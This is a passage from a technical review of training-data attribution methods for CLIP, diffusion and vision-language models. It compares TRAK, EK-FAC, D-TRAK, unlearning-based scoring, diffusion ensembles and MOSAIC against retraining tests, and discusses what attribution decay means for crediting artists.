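Park and colleagues trained their models with Adam, in batches of 600, on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. They computed TRAK scores from 100 trained models and compared TRAK with two baselines, TracIn and a ranking of training pairs by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of the query.

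The queries were 100 image–caption pairs from the validation set. For each query and method, Park and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training pairs, retrained from scratch, and measured how far the similarity between the query's image and caption fell, averaging over ten runs. They expressed the fall as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image–caption similarity in the dataset.

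| Method used to choose 400 pairs for removal | Fall in the query's similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.11 |
| TracIn | No significant effect |

The 400 pairs were less than 0.5% of the training set, so TRAK found a small group that mattered a lot for each query. These were often not the pairs a person would choose. One query showed giraffes, but its caption did not mention them. The training pairs with the closest embeddings all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top pairs had captions containing "a couple of animals" and did not always show giraffes. For another query, TRAK gave a negative score to the closest pair, which showed a polar bear.

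This is good evidence that TRAK can find important training pairs despite ignoring part of the loss. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking, because Park and colleagues did not report an LDS for CLIP.

The image encoder was a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and the text encoder was a transformer, so TRAK worked on a model that was partly a transformer. But TRAK's scores combined gradients from both encoders, so the experiment cannot show how well it handled either encoder alone. The experiment also did not test CLIP models that use a vision transformer for images.

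### Influence functions for losses that do not split

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) addresses the coupling by writing the training loss as L(θ, b), where b is a list of ones and zeros recording which examples are present. This covers any loss that is still defined when an example is missing, even if it doesn't split into a separate term for each example.

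The usual derivation gives an example slightly less weight, which is impossible here because b allows an example only to be present or absent. Deng and colleagues instead compare the gradients of two complete losses, one with example z and one without it. The shift in parameters from removing z is then approximately

H⁻¹ [∇L(θ, all examples) − ∇L(θ, all except z)],

where H is the Hessian of the complete loss. If the loss is an ordinary sum, every term except z's own cancels, which leaves the standard influence function. For the three-pair batch, the difference would also include the changes in the losses of A and C.

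They tested the formula against leave-one-out retraining on three kinds of model. The first, Cox regression, predicts survival by comparing each patient who dies with those still at risk. The second ranks items by relevance to a query. The third uses a contrastive loss to learn embeddings for the members of a karate club from random walks through their friendship network.

| Model and data | Formula against retraining | Retraining against retraining |
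|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 |
| Network embedding, karate club | 0.407 | 0.419 |

*Pearson correlation. The last column compares two rounds of leave-one-out retraining with different random seeds.*

The formula did as well as a second round of retraining for Cox regression and somewhat worse for ranking. The karate club result is the most relevant to CLIP and the hardest to interpret. An estimate free of random noise could exceed 0.419, which Deng and colleagues treat as an upper limit. If the noise in the two rounds is independent, a perfect prediction of the average effect would correlate at about 0.65 (the square root of 0.419) with either round. The formula may therefore have missed some of the predictable effect.

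The method was up to 1,097 times as fast as retraining for Cox regression but less than twice as fast for the karate club network. All the models tested were small, and none was a CLIP model. A direct implementation for CLIP would have to recompute the loss of a whole batch to score one image-text pair.

### Later tests on CLIP models

Researchers have published few retraining tests of attribution on CLIP-type models since 2023. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) introduced ECIF, which gives each pair one score for its own matching problem and another for its role as a negative for other pairs. In the three-pair example, B's two roles contribute almost equally to the fall in total loss.

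The second score should depend on the share of probability that other images and captions give to the pair. The printed formula inverts this fraction, which would make the least similar negatives look the most important. The results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the code has the same error.

The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, using LoRA, then removed 10% of the training data and retrained. On Food101, a set of food photographs, accuracy was 84.9% after they removed random examples and 84.8% after they removed either the examples ECIF rated most valuable or those it rated most harmful. ECIF's estimates were within 0.1 points of these figures, but a method that always predicted no change would have been about as accurate. In another test, they deliberately mislabelled some training data, and the eight pairs ECIF ranked as most suspect were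 all mislabelled.

In *CHIPS*, Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2025) used attribution to choose training data. They argue that standard methods misrank CLIP's training pairs partly because approximations that treat blocks of parameters separately miss the interaction between the two encoders. Their method, CHIPS, uses only the gradients of the temperature and of the last layer in each encoder. On 100,000 medical pairs, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with one based on all the parameters. This correlation doesn't show that either ranking predicts the effects of retraining on different data, and restricting TRAK to the last layer had greatly reduced its LDS on CIFAR-10.

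CHIPS also represents the coupling by adding products of gradients from different pairs to its estimate of the curvature. But averaged over a large dataset, these products are close to the average gradient multiplied by itself, so they cannot represent which pairs compete with each other. CHIPS then multiplies each score by two further weights, one favouring pairs the model has not yet learned and one favouring pairs that resemble the target data.

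Zhuang and colleagues started with a ViT-B/16 CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs. They trained it further on subsets of 24 million medical pairs and measured its average accuracy on 17 medical tasks.

| Selection method | 10% of the data | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 25.3 | 26.4 | 24.0 |
| TracIn | 26.5 | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| TRAK | 25.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
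| CHIPS, without the two weights | 26.0 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| CHIPS | 27.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

*Average accuracy in per cent. The model scored 23.5 before this training and 31.5 after training on all the data.*

TRAK did slightly better than random selection with 10% of the data and worse with 20% or 30%. All three general-purpose gradient methods did worse than random selection with 30%, while CHIPS did better at every size, even without its extra weights. Adapting attribution to CLIP therefore seems to help with choosing data.

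The result is consistent with TRAK's success on COCO, because the tasks differ. Park and colleagues removed a few hundred pairs to weaken one association, whereas Zhuang and colleagues chose millions of pairs to improve average accuracy. A method can identify individually useful pairs and still choose a poor training set if many of them are redundant.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured the effects of training pairs but did not test an attribution method. They trained one CLIP model on data that included 5,000 candidate COCO pairs and another on data without them. For each candidate, they compared how well the two models matched its image and caption, relative to unrelated images and captions. Most of their experiments used a ViT-Base image encoder.

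When Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions of 500 candidate pairs, the average effect of training on those pairs was 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned ones. They also removed the pairs with the largest effects and retrained the model. Removing up to 100 pairs improved ImageNet accuracy, but somewhere between 400 and 800, accuracy became worse than when pairs were removed at random. They suggest that wrong captions harm the model, while unusual but correct pairs help it.

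These measurements could serve as ground truth for a pair's influence on itself, but they don't show which other pairs led the model to match a new image with its caption. None of these three studies repeated Park and colleagues' test, which removes training examples chosen for each query, on a CLIP model with a vision transformer.

### From COCO to web-scale training

One common COCO training split contains 113,287 images with 566,435 captions, according to *Flow-CLIP* (2026). Zhuang and colleagues adapted CLIP models pretrained on 400 million or 2.5 billion image-text pairs. The larger figure is about 22,000 times the number of images in the COCO split.

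TRAK's storage grows in proportion to the number of training pairs. With the 20,000 numbers per pair that Park and colleagues used, at two bytes each, the gradients for 2.5 billion pairs would need 100 terabytes for each model that TRAK averages over. Training 100 models on that many pairs would be a much greater obstacle.

Zhuang and colleagues also trained with larger batches, of 32,768 pairs, so each pair had about 55 times as many negatives as in the COCO experiment. A larger batch is more likely to contain close competitors, such as the wolf in the three-pair example, and a simulated batch of 300 would usually not include them.

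A retraining test on a web collection would also have to remove far more than 400 pairs, because a model could still learn the same association from near-copies that remain. If the COCO experiment used one caption for each of 113,287 images, the 400 pairs it removed were about 0.35% of the training set. The same share of 2.5 billion pairs is about 9 million.

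## Text-to-image and other diffusion models

Many image generators are diffusion models, and some use CLIP to encode their prompts. Diffusion models avoid CLIP's coupling problem because their training loss has a separate term for each training image. But generating a picture takes many passes through the network, so researchers first have to decide which output to attribute.

### From noise to a picture

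A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training procedure takes a training image x, picks a noise level t, usually between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε.

The number aₜ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. A network called the denoiser receives the noisy image, the noise level and, in a text-to-image model, the caption. It returns a prediction ε̂ of the noise ε. The loss is the squared error ‖ε̂ − ε‖², averaged over noise levels and noise samples.

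For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, aₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 1. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the denoiser predicts noise of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the implied value of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the current picture and the model removes some of it. The standard procedure takes 1,000 steps, and faster versions take about 50. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed form of the picture and decodes it at the end.

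The usual denoiser in attribution research is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. These U-Nets combine convolutional and attention layers, so they fall between convolutional networks and transformers. Some newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, use a transformer as the denoiser.

### Which output to attribute

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that the most natural output to study is the probability of generating the finished picture. A copyright holder, for example, might want to know whether removing certain works from the training data would have made a picture much less likely. But this probability is hard to compute, and its gradient is even harder to compute.

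They consider three substitutes. The simplest is the training loss on the finished picture, computed as if the picture were another training image. The second is the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability that combines the same errors with different weights for each noise level. The third is the probability of the exact sequence of noisy pictures that led to the result, which requires a record of that sequence.

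Georgiev and colleagues (2023) instead attributed individual steps, with a method called Journey TRAK. They argued that different steps reveal different kinds of similarity between the generated picture and the training images. For instance, a training image might affect the layout at an early step but have little effect on the details added later.

The finished picture is still useful for checking the scores. Georgiev and colleagues found that two models trained separately on the same data produce similar pictures from the same starting noise. An evaluator can therefore remove some training images, retrain, and see how much the picture changes.

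### D-TRAK's puzzle

TRAK's usual output function needs the probability of the correct class, which a diffusion model doesn't have. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) first used the training loss as the output function instead. This makes the factor that replaces TRAK's 1 − p_z always equal to 1, as *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) also explains.

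They found by chance that a different function, ‖ε̂‖², worked much better. This is the squared size of the predicted noise, and it ignores the noise actually added. Nothing in the theory justified using it to predict changes in the loss. They called the resulting method D-TRAK.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
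| TracIn | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Journey TRAK | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |

*LDS on generated pictures, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels*

CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 photographs of cars and horses from CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues trained a U-Net with 35.7 million parameters from scratch for both CIFAR datasets. They used LoRA to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, which also uses a U-Net, on the ArtBench datasets of paintings in two or five styles.

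TRAK's scores on diffusion models are low, but they come from a single trained model, and TRAK also scored only about 0.1 on a cat-and-dog classifier when it used a single network. The low scores therefore don't show that TRAK works worse on diffusion models than on classifiers. TRAK outscored TracIn on diffusion models, as it had on classifiers.

Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients. The gradient of the loss is 2(ε̂ − ε)∇ε̂, and the gradient of D-TRAK's function is 2ε̂∇ε̂. In the one-pixel example, the coefficients of ∇ε̂ are −0.2 and 1.8. Subtracting the true noise removes most of the signal whenever the denoiser predicts well. The researchers then tried a range of mixtures of ε̂ and ε. LDS was lowest for the equal mixture, which gives the true loss, and higher on either side of it.

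This resembles a result from fine-tuned language models, where dropping the factor 1 − p stopped well-learned tokens from losing their weight. But Zheng and colleagues presented it as a plausible reading of their results and said they had no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

Removal tests also favoured D-TRAK. On CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues took 60 generated pictures and, for each one, removed the 1,000 training images with the highest attribution scores, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same noise. The median CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.881 for D-TRAK and 0.943 for TRAK, so removing the images D-TRAK ranked highest changed the pictures more. On ArtBench-2, the medians were 0.769 for D-TRAK and 0.840 for TRAK.

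D-TRAK's advantage depended partly on how much computation TRAK used. On ArtBench-2, TRAK reached an LDS comparable to D-TRAK's when it averaged over 1,000 noise levels and used its best checkpoint. However, identifying that checkpoint requires retraining many models to measure the LDS.

### A different approximation of the curvature

Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute part of the puzzle to how TRAK approximates curvature. Their own method uses EK-FAC with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For a squared error, this Hessian depends on how sensitive the prediction is to the parameters but not on the true noise, so replacing the true noise with zero, as D-TRAK effectively does, would leave it unchanged.

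TRAK builds its curvature matrix from the gradients of the training losses. If the prediction in the one-pixel example changes by 1 for each unit change in a parameter, the Gauss-Newton curvature is 2. TRAK's value is (−0.2)² = 0.04, and D-TRAK's is 1.8² = 3.24. If the prediction were perfect, TRAK's curvature would be zero even though the network was just as sensitive to the parameter. In a real model, averaging over noise and many images complicates the comparison.

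EK-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting. It also beat D-TRAK when it used the loss as its output, without D-TRAK's unexplained substitution. EK-FAC was less sensitive to damping than TRAK and D-TRAK, which often failed completely if the damping constant was too small.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' argument about curvature only partly explains the result, because D-TRAK's substitution also changes the gradients of the query and the training images. And when they built EK-FAC from the actual noise instead of noise sampled from the model's predictions, its LDS fell only slightly. They suggest that the way EK-FAC handles image positions had already fixed one weakness of TRAK's matrix, its coverage of too few directions.

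Experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues support using EK-FAC on mixed architectures. They applied it to U-Nets with both convolutional and attention layers, treating each as a linear layer that the network reuses at many positions, and tested it on small images from CIFAR and larger paintings from ArtBench. DataInf had avoided the closely related K-FAC on the grounds that it depended heavily on the architecture.

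Grosse and colleagues had compressed language models' query gradients to a low rank with almost no effect on the scores, but this did not work well for diffusion models. A diffusion gradient averages many noise samples, so it lacks the structure that makes such compression possible. Storing each gradient value in eight bits worked much better. For 200 queries on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC took about 41 hours on one A100 GPU and TRAK took about 15.

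Even EK-FAC predicted the direction of the changes badly. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed half of the training data and retrained, the loss on generated pictures almost always rose, but the scores predicted rises and falls about equally often. The LDS doesn't penalise this error because it compares only order. Scores computed from the loss also predicted changes in the ELBO better than scores computed from the ELBO itself, so the "wrong" output can work better here, as it does in D-TRAK.

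### Making ground truth by tuning

Retraining Stable Diffusion without selected images would take far too much computation. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on an added image, called an exemplar, and generated pictures with the tuned model. The exemplar must have influenced those pictures, so a good attribution method should rank it highly.

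The researchers fine-tuned more than 18,000 models, taking about six minutes for each. They tuned some on one photograph of an object and others on a small collection of art in one style, averaging about seven images. The models produced more than 4 million pictures.

They used the pictures to test image search, which compares pictures without examining the generator. For each picture, the search had to find the exemplars among a million images from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion. The top ten results included 19% to 55% of the exemplars for objects, depending on the image encoder, and 17% to 23% for styles. Random guessing would find about one in 100,000. Training a small extra layer on the new dataset improved the results, even for artists and kinds of object it wasn't trained on.

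The test has a clear answer, but it is unusual because a few images that a model sees repeatedly at the end of training have much more influence than an ordinary image among hundreds of millions. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on larger sets of unrelated photographs. Performance on the original test predicted performance on sets of 10 or 100 images fairly well, but was less predictive for sets of 1,000. They also acknowledge that pretraining images influence every picture a model generates, so some answers counted as wrong may be partly right.

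### Unlearning the generated picture

Four of the same researchers and a fifth colleague then tested attribution by retraining. In Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, the method makes the model forget the generated picture q and then checks which training images it has also forgotten. If F approximates the curvature and N is the number of training images, one unlearning step gives

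θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ),

where α sets the size of the step. The score of training image z is the rise in its loss, L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ).

To first order, this rise is (α/N) ∇L(z) · F⁻¹ ∇L(q), the same product as in an influence function. Swapping the query and the training image does not change the product, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. With the swap, the model has to unlearn only the query image, and the method can then measure the loss on each training image directly instead of estimating it from a gradient.

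Wang and colleagues tested the method on a U-Net trained on about 118,000 MS COCO photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the training images each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch.

| Method | Rise in loss, 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed | Similarity of regenerated picture, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
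| DataInf | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Journey TRAK | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.75 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| DINO image similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

*Loss in thousandths. A lower CLIP similarity means that the picture changed more.*

In the random baseline, the loss rose by 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 images were removed, probably because a newly trained model fits the original model's picture less well whichever images are removed. Unlearning and D-TRAK roughly tied on loss, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 and standard errors of 0.16 to 0.33, but D-TRAK changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more.

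DINO beat TRAK when 4,000 images were removed, even though DINO is a general-purpose image encoder with no access to the generator. On CLIP, however, TRAK did much better than comparing embeddings. Visual search may work well for generated pictures because visually similar training photographs often influence them, leaving less room for an accurate influence score to improve the results.

Without a curvature correction, unlearning with a plain gradient step did no better than random removal. Wang and colleagues also got better results when they changed only part of the cross-attention layers, through which the caption affects the picture. With 4,000 images removed, the loss rose by 9.8, compared with 8.4 when they changed all the parameters. Attribution in this hybrid network worked best through an attention component, the kind of layer Grosse and colleagues left out of their language model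 scores.

The original version of the method approximates the curvature separately for each parameter. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with EK-FAC, which improved the results, but each query took two hours on 100,000 images. The researchers therefore trained an image-and-text encoder to imitate the rankings, which reduced the query time to a few seconds. On MS COCO, they tested the encoder by retraining, but on Stable Diffusion they could check only whether it reproduced the slower method's rankings, not whether those rankings were correct.

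### Diffusion ensembles

Zheng Dai and David Gifford instead designed a generator that makes removal easy. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), they trained models on different, possibly overlapping batches of images and had the models generate each picture together. Their much larger study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes its main results.

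The researchers remove an image from a diffusion ensemble by switching off every member trained on it. Suppose an ensemble has four members whose noise predictions for one pixel are 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.90. If the first two members were trained on a particular photograph, switching them off changes the average to 0.85. Averaging the remaining members' predictions at every step, starting from the original noise, produces the picture that the ensemble would have made without the photograph.

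Switching off every member trained on the photograph requires no gradient or curvature calculations, and leaves only members that were not trained on it. Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient large-scale deletion. It is exact in that no influence of the photograph remains. But switching off a member also removes everything else that member learned, so the result can differ from retraining the same members with only that photograph removed from their data.

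Dai and Gifford compared the ensembles with 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. The ensembles and the ordinary models produced about equally good pictures by standard measures. Dai says the ensembles did very poorly with little data but improved faster than ordinary models as the data grew.

### Attribution decay

For each generated picture, the researchers produced the alternatives that the ensemble would have made without each piece of training data. A piece could be a single image or a group, such as all of one artist's work or all the photographs of one person. The researchers defined the counterfactual radius as the distance from the original picture to the most different alternative, which measures the largest effect that removing any one piece could have had.

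Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including CIFAR-10, ArtBench and CelebA, a set of faces. As datasets grew, the radius shrank according to an inverse power law, a pattern they call attribution decay. At the larger sizes, they could often remove any training image, or all the images by any one artist, and the generated picture hardly changed.

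The researchers tested whether the decay occurs simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, and the decay persisted. It also appeared with a fixed number of passes through the data, with text prompts and class labels, and under four measures of similarity.

### Ensembles and ordinary networks

Similar picture quality doesn't establish that an ensemble depends on its data in the same way as an ordinary network, because two generators can make equally good pictures while relying on different training images. Averaging could also cause some of the decay. If the ensembles trained on larger datasets had more members, switching off one member would change the average less, even if each member depended just as strongly on the images it saw.

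The best evidence against this explanation comes from 1,282 models that Dai and Gifford trained separately, without switching members off. The decay appeared there too, though only at a small scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had already found something similar in ordinary U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10. Models trained on different subsets produced different pictures from the same noise until the number of training images passed a certain threshold, after which their pictures and the probabilities they assigned to those pictures were nearly identical.

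Together, these results make attribution decay likely in ordinary diffusion models as well, but they don't guarantee it for a particular commercial model. Gifford says that companies that want to prove their outputs don't derive from individual works would need to change their models. MIT's account doesn't include the architecture of the ensemble members, so the result can't be credited to either convolution or attention. The largest dataset was also thousands of times smaller than the biggest web collections, which contain billions of images.

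### What removing an artist shows

One of Dai and Gifford's examples is a picture generated by a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists. They removed each artist's work in turn and generated the picture again. If the picture barely changes each time, no single artist's work was necessary for it as long as the work of the other 743 remained.

That finding is narrower than a claim that the artists had no influence. Two painters with nearly the same style can replace each other in the training data, as duplicate sentences can in text, so removing both might change the picture completely even if removing either one changes little. Copies and imitations cause the same problem. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings. Dai says such cases are speculative, but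 the model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of it remained in other images.

The MS COCO tests show that groups can still matter when single images may not. Removing 500 photographs chosen for a particular picture, 0.4% of the data, raised the loss on that picture by 0.0056, compared with 0.0035 for 500 random photographs. The dataset was nearly as large as the largest that Dai and Gifford used. But Wang and colleagues chose a new group for each picture, whereas an artist's works form a group chosen in advance. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a style or other group by briefly training the original model further, which could make it practical to test more combinations.

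The evidence therefore suggests that some pictures have no single attributable source, if attribution means that removing the source would change the picture. Such pictures could still have many sources. If each of 160,000 images contributed an equal, tiny share, removing any one of them would have no noticeable effect, but the picture would still depend entirely on the collection. Language models may also learn some facts from many examples that each contribute little.

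The finding also doesn't settle whether a picture is a copy. A model can reproduce a photograph that appears many times in its training data, and deleting one copy may change nothing. MIT wrote that the question of which work a picture came from "may often have no answer", a weaker claim than the one in Gizmodo's *Artists want to prove their work was stolen by AI*, which reported that tracing a picture to a particular work is impossible. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, concludes that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

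### Vanishing effects and failing estimators

Attribution decay could lower the score of even a perfect attribution method on a retraining test. Suppose the true effects of different removals have a standard deviation of 1, and retraining noise also has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect method would have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the measured effects. If the true effects shrink to a tenth while the noise stays the same, its correlation falls to 0.10.

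Averaging 100 training runs for each removal would also cut the noise to a tenth, raising the score back to 0.71. Averaging would not help a method whose scores were unrelated to the true effects. Another check is how well one round of retraining predicts another. The karate club test used this check too, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues included such a comparison in their LDS tests.

On CIFAR-2, D-TRAK scored 0.257 and TRAK scored 0.159 against the same retrained models, so part of TRAK's shortfall must come from the method itself. D-TRAK's score fell to 0.161 on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that attribution is harder with more data, but smaller true effects could also lower the score, and the LDS alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

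The distinction matters when attribution scores are used to pay artists. If no individual image has an effect, an accurate method should give every image a score near zero, but a ranking still puts some image first. A payment scheme that rescales the scores to add up to a fixed sum will pay out the full amount even when the differences between images are mostly noise.

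## Vision-language models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answers in text. Developers usually train these models to predict the words of the correct answer. Each training example has its own term in the loss, so the standard influence function applies, without the coupling between examples that complicates attribution for CLIP. But the model may have learned an answer from either the image or the text in a training example.

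### Image patches and words in one sequence

*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. Each image vector, or image token, corresponds to a patch of the picture, so a score for that token can be drawn on the image.

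Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, use this property in MOSAIC, a method that estimates each training example's influence and then divides it among concepts, phrases and image regions. They tested it on two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA for three tasks:

- **VizWiz:** writing captions for photographs taken by blind people.
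- **CheXpert:** judging whether a finding on a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart, is absent, uncertain or present.
- **GQA:** answering questions about the objects in a picture and how they relate to each other.

### Dividing influence among features

At each token, the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-2B is a list of 2,048 numbers, few of which correspond to a recognisable concept by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a longer one that is mostly zeros. In MOSAIC, the longer list has 8,192 entries, called features, and at most 128 of them can be active (nonzero) at any token. A decoder reconstructs the original numbers from the active features. Because so few can be active at once, many features become specific to one thing, such as bottles.

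In MOSAIC, Yao and colleagues train one autoencoder on both image and text tokens, so the same feature can respond to a picture of a bottle and to the word "bottle". In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, many features are active across most of the image. MOSAIC's training penalises such broad activation and rewards features that respond to both a phrase and the matching image region, which it identifies from the model's attention. On GQA with Qwen, these changes reduced the share of the image where a feature was active from 69% to 12%.

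The autoencoder sits just past the middle of the model, so the later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activity. This lowered Gemma's accuracy on GQA slightly, from 59.1% to 58.7%, but inserting the autoencoder seven layers earlier lowered it to 33.2%.

The influence calculation covers about 600 million parameters, all in the layers after the autoencoder, so it leaves out the vision encoder. LoRA usually trains far fewer parameters in a model of this size, so the scores apparently describe changes to weights that fine-tuning kept frozen.

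MOSAIC first uses EK-FAC to estimate I, the change in the query's loss if a training example had more weight. It then asks how I depends on each feature in that training example. If a feature has strength r at one token, its contribution there is

r × ∂I/∂r.

For example, suppose the bottle feature has strength 2 at one image patch and strength 1 at the word "bottle". If I changes at a rate of −0.1 per unit of strength at the patch and −0.3 at the word, the contributions are −0.2 and −0.3. The feature contributes −0.5 in total, and 40% of that comes from the image patch. The negative sign means the feature makes the training example more helpful for the query. Adding the contributions within a phrase or an image region gives the influence of that part of the example.

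The contributions may not add up to the original score. For example, if the score I were −r₁r₂, with feature strengths r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, it would be −6, but each feature would receive a contribution of −6, for a total of −12. The contributions are therefore better read as a guide to which features matter than as exact shares of the influence.

### Choosing a curvature approximation

Yao and colleagues tried three other approaches to curvature before settling on EK-FAC. They began with the raw Hessian and an iterative solver called conjugate gradients, which assumes that curvature is positive in every direction. The Hessian had many directions of negative curvature, and the results depended on when the solver stopped. The largest influence score was 0.19 after 10 steps, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten most influential examples after 10 steps were still in the top ten after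 160.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative curvature, but the solver still failed to converge reliably, even with strong damping. Each attempt also took much more computation than the alternatives.

Yao and colleagues built the empirical Fisher, which averages the outer product of each training gradient with itself, from 32 examples. Correcting the query's gradient with it had little effect. The cosine similarity between the gradient before and after was 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees, so the method was close to plain gradient similarity. This failure is harder to notice because the solver was accurate and separate groups of examples gave almost the same influence rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993.

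This happened because 32 gradients can describe the curvature in at most 32 of about 600 million directions, which leaves only damping in the others. The gradients were also nearly at right angles to one another, so doubling the number of examples increased the share of the query's gradient that they covered by a factor of only about 1.3. Li, Zhao and colleagues had suspected that damping was turning influence functions into gradient similarity on fine-tuned language models. Here, Yao and colleagues measured the effect directly and found that it was caused by too small a sample.

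EK-FAC avoids this limit by approximating the curvature layer by layer, using each layer's inputs and output gradients. On small problems where Yao and colleagues could calculate the target curvature exactly, EK-FAC's results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact ones. This supports the approximation but doesn't test the rankings of training examples on the two real models.

The failures don't appear to be specific to images. Koh and Liang's small convolutional network also had directions of negative curvature, and 32 gradients would span only a tiny part of the parameter space of any network with 600 million parameters.

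### The imbalance between image and text tokens

Image tokens make up about 78% of a CheXpert sequence and 93% of a VizWiz sequence, so they could dominate the influence scores by number alone. Yao and colleagues tried two corrections.

One study corrected its curvature estimate by giving image and text tokens equal total weight. It tested this correction by removing the 200 most influential features and measuring how far the caption score fell. The score fell by 91.3% without the correction and 77.8% with it, so the correction made the method worse at finding important features.

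The other correction balanced the image and text contributions after the curvature calculation, and it barely changed the rankings of training examples. The new and old rankings had a correlation of 0.994, and the top example was the same for all 60 queries.

Yao and colleagues explain this by saying that the two kinds of token activate many of the same features in similar proportions. Some of that overlap comes from the method, because the autoencoder's training favors features that respond to both images and text. An influence calculation that didn't use MOSAIC's features might give a different result.

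### Removing features

To test whether the features affect the model's answers, Yao and colleagues added up each feature's influence across the training examples retrieved for a query. They then removed the highest-ranked features and checked whether the answer changed. On GQA with Gemma, removing the top 256 features by influence changed 38.3% of answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. Keeping only the top 64 features by influence preserved 75.0% of answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. The percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 60 questions, but the gaps are large even for a sample that small, and the other datasets showed similar trends.

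This is good evidence that the influence ranking finds features the model needs for its answers, but it isn't evidence that the ranking identifies the right training examples, because the test never changed the training data. If a query shows a medicine bottle, many training examples with bottles would lead to the bottle feature, including examples that had no effect on the answer. The test could therefore succeed even if MOSAIC ranked those examples in the wrong order.

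The evidence for the selected training examples is a set of illustrations. When the model answered "jeans" to a question about what a man was wearing, the three training examples ranked most influential also had "jeans" as the answer. For a chest X-ray showing oedema (excess fluid), the top example's question was about a different finding, but its report described congested blood vessels in the lungs, a closely related sign. These examples are plausible, but a text search for "jeans" could have found the first three.

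### Removing the image

Yao and colleagues also computed influence scores for the same queries with the image removed. They compared the scores with and without the image, for both features and training examples, and concluded that removing the image changes which training examples influence an answer but leaves the influential features comparatively stable.

| Data and model | Overlap between example lists | Correlation, features | Correlation, examples in either list | Correlation, examples in both lists |
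|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | 0.599 | −0.564 | 0.260 |
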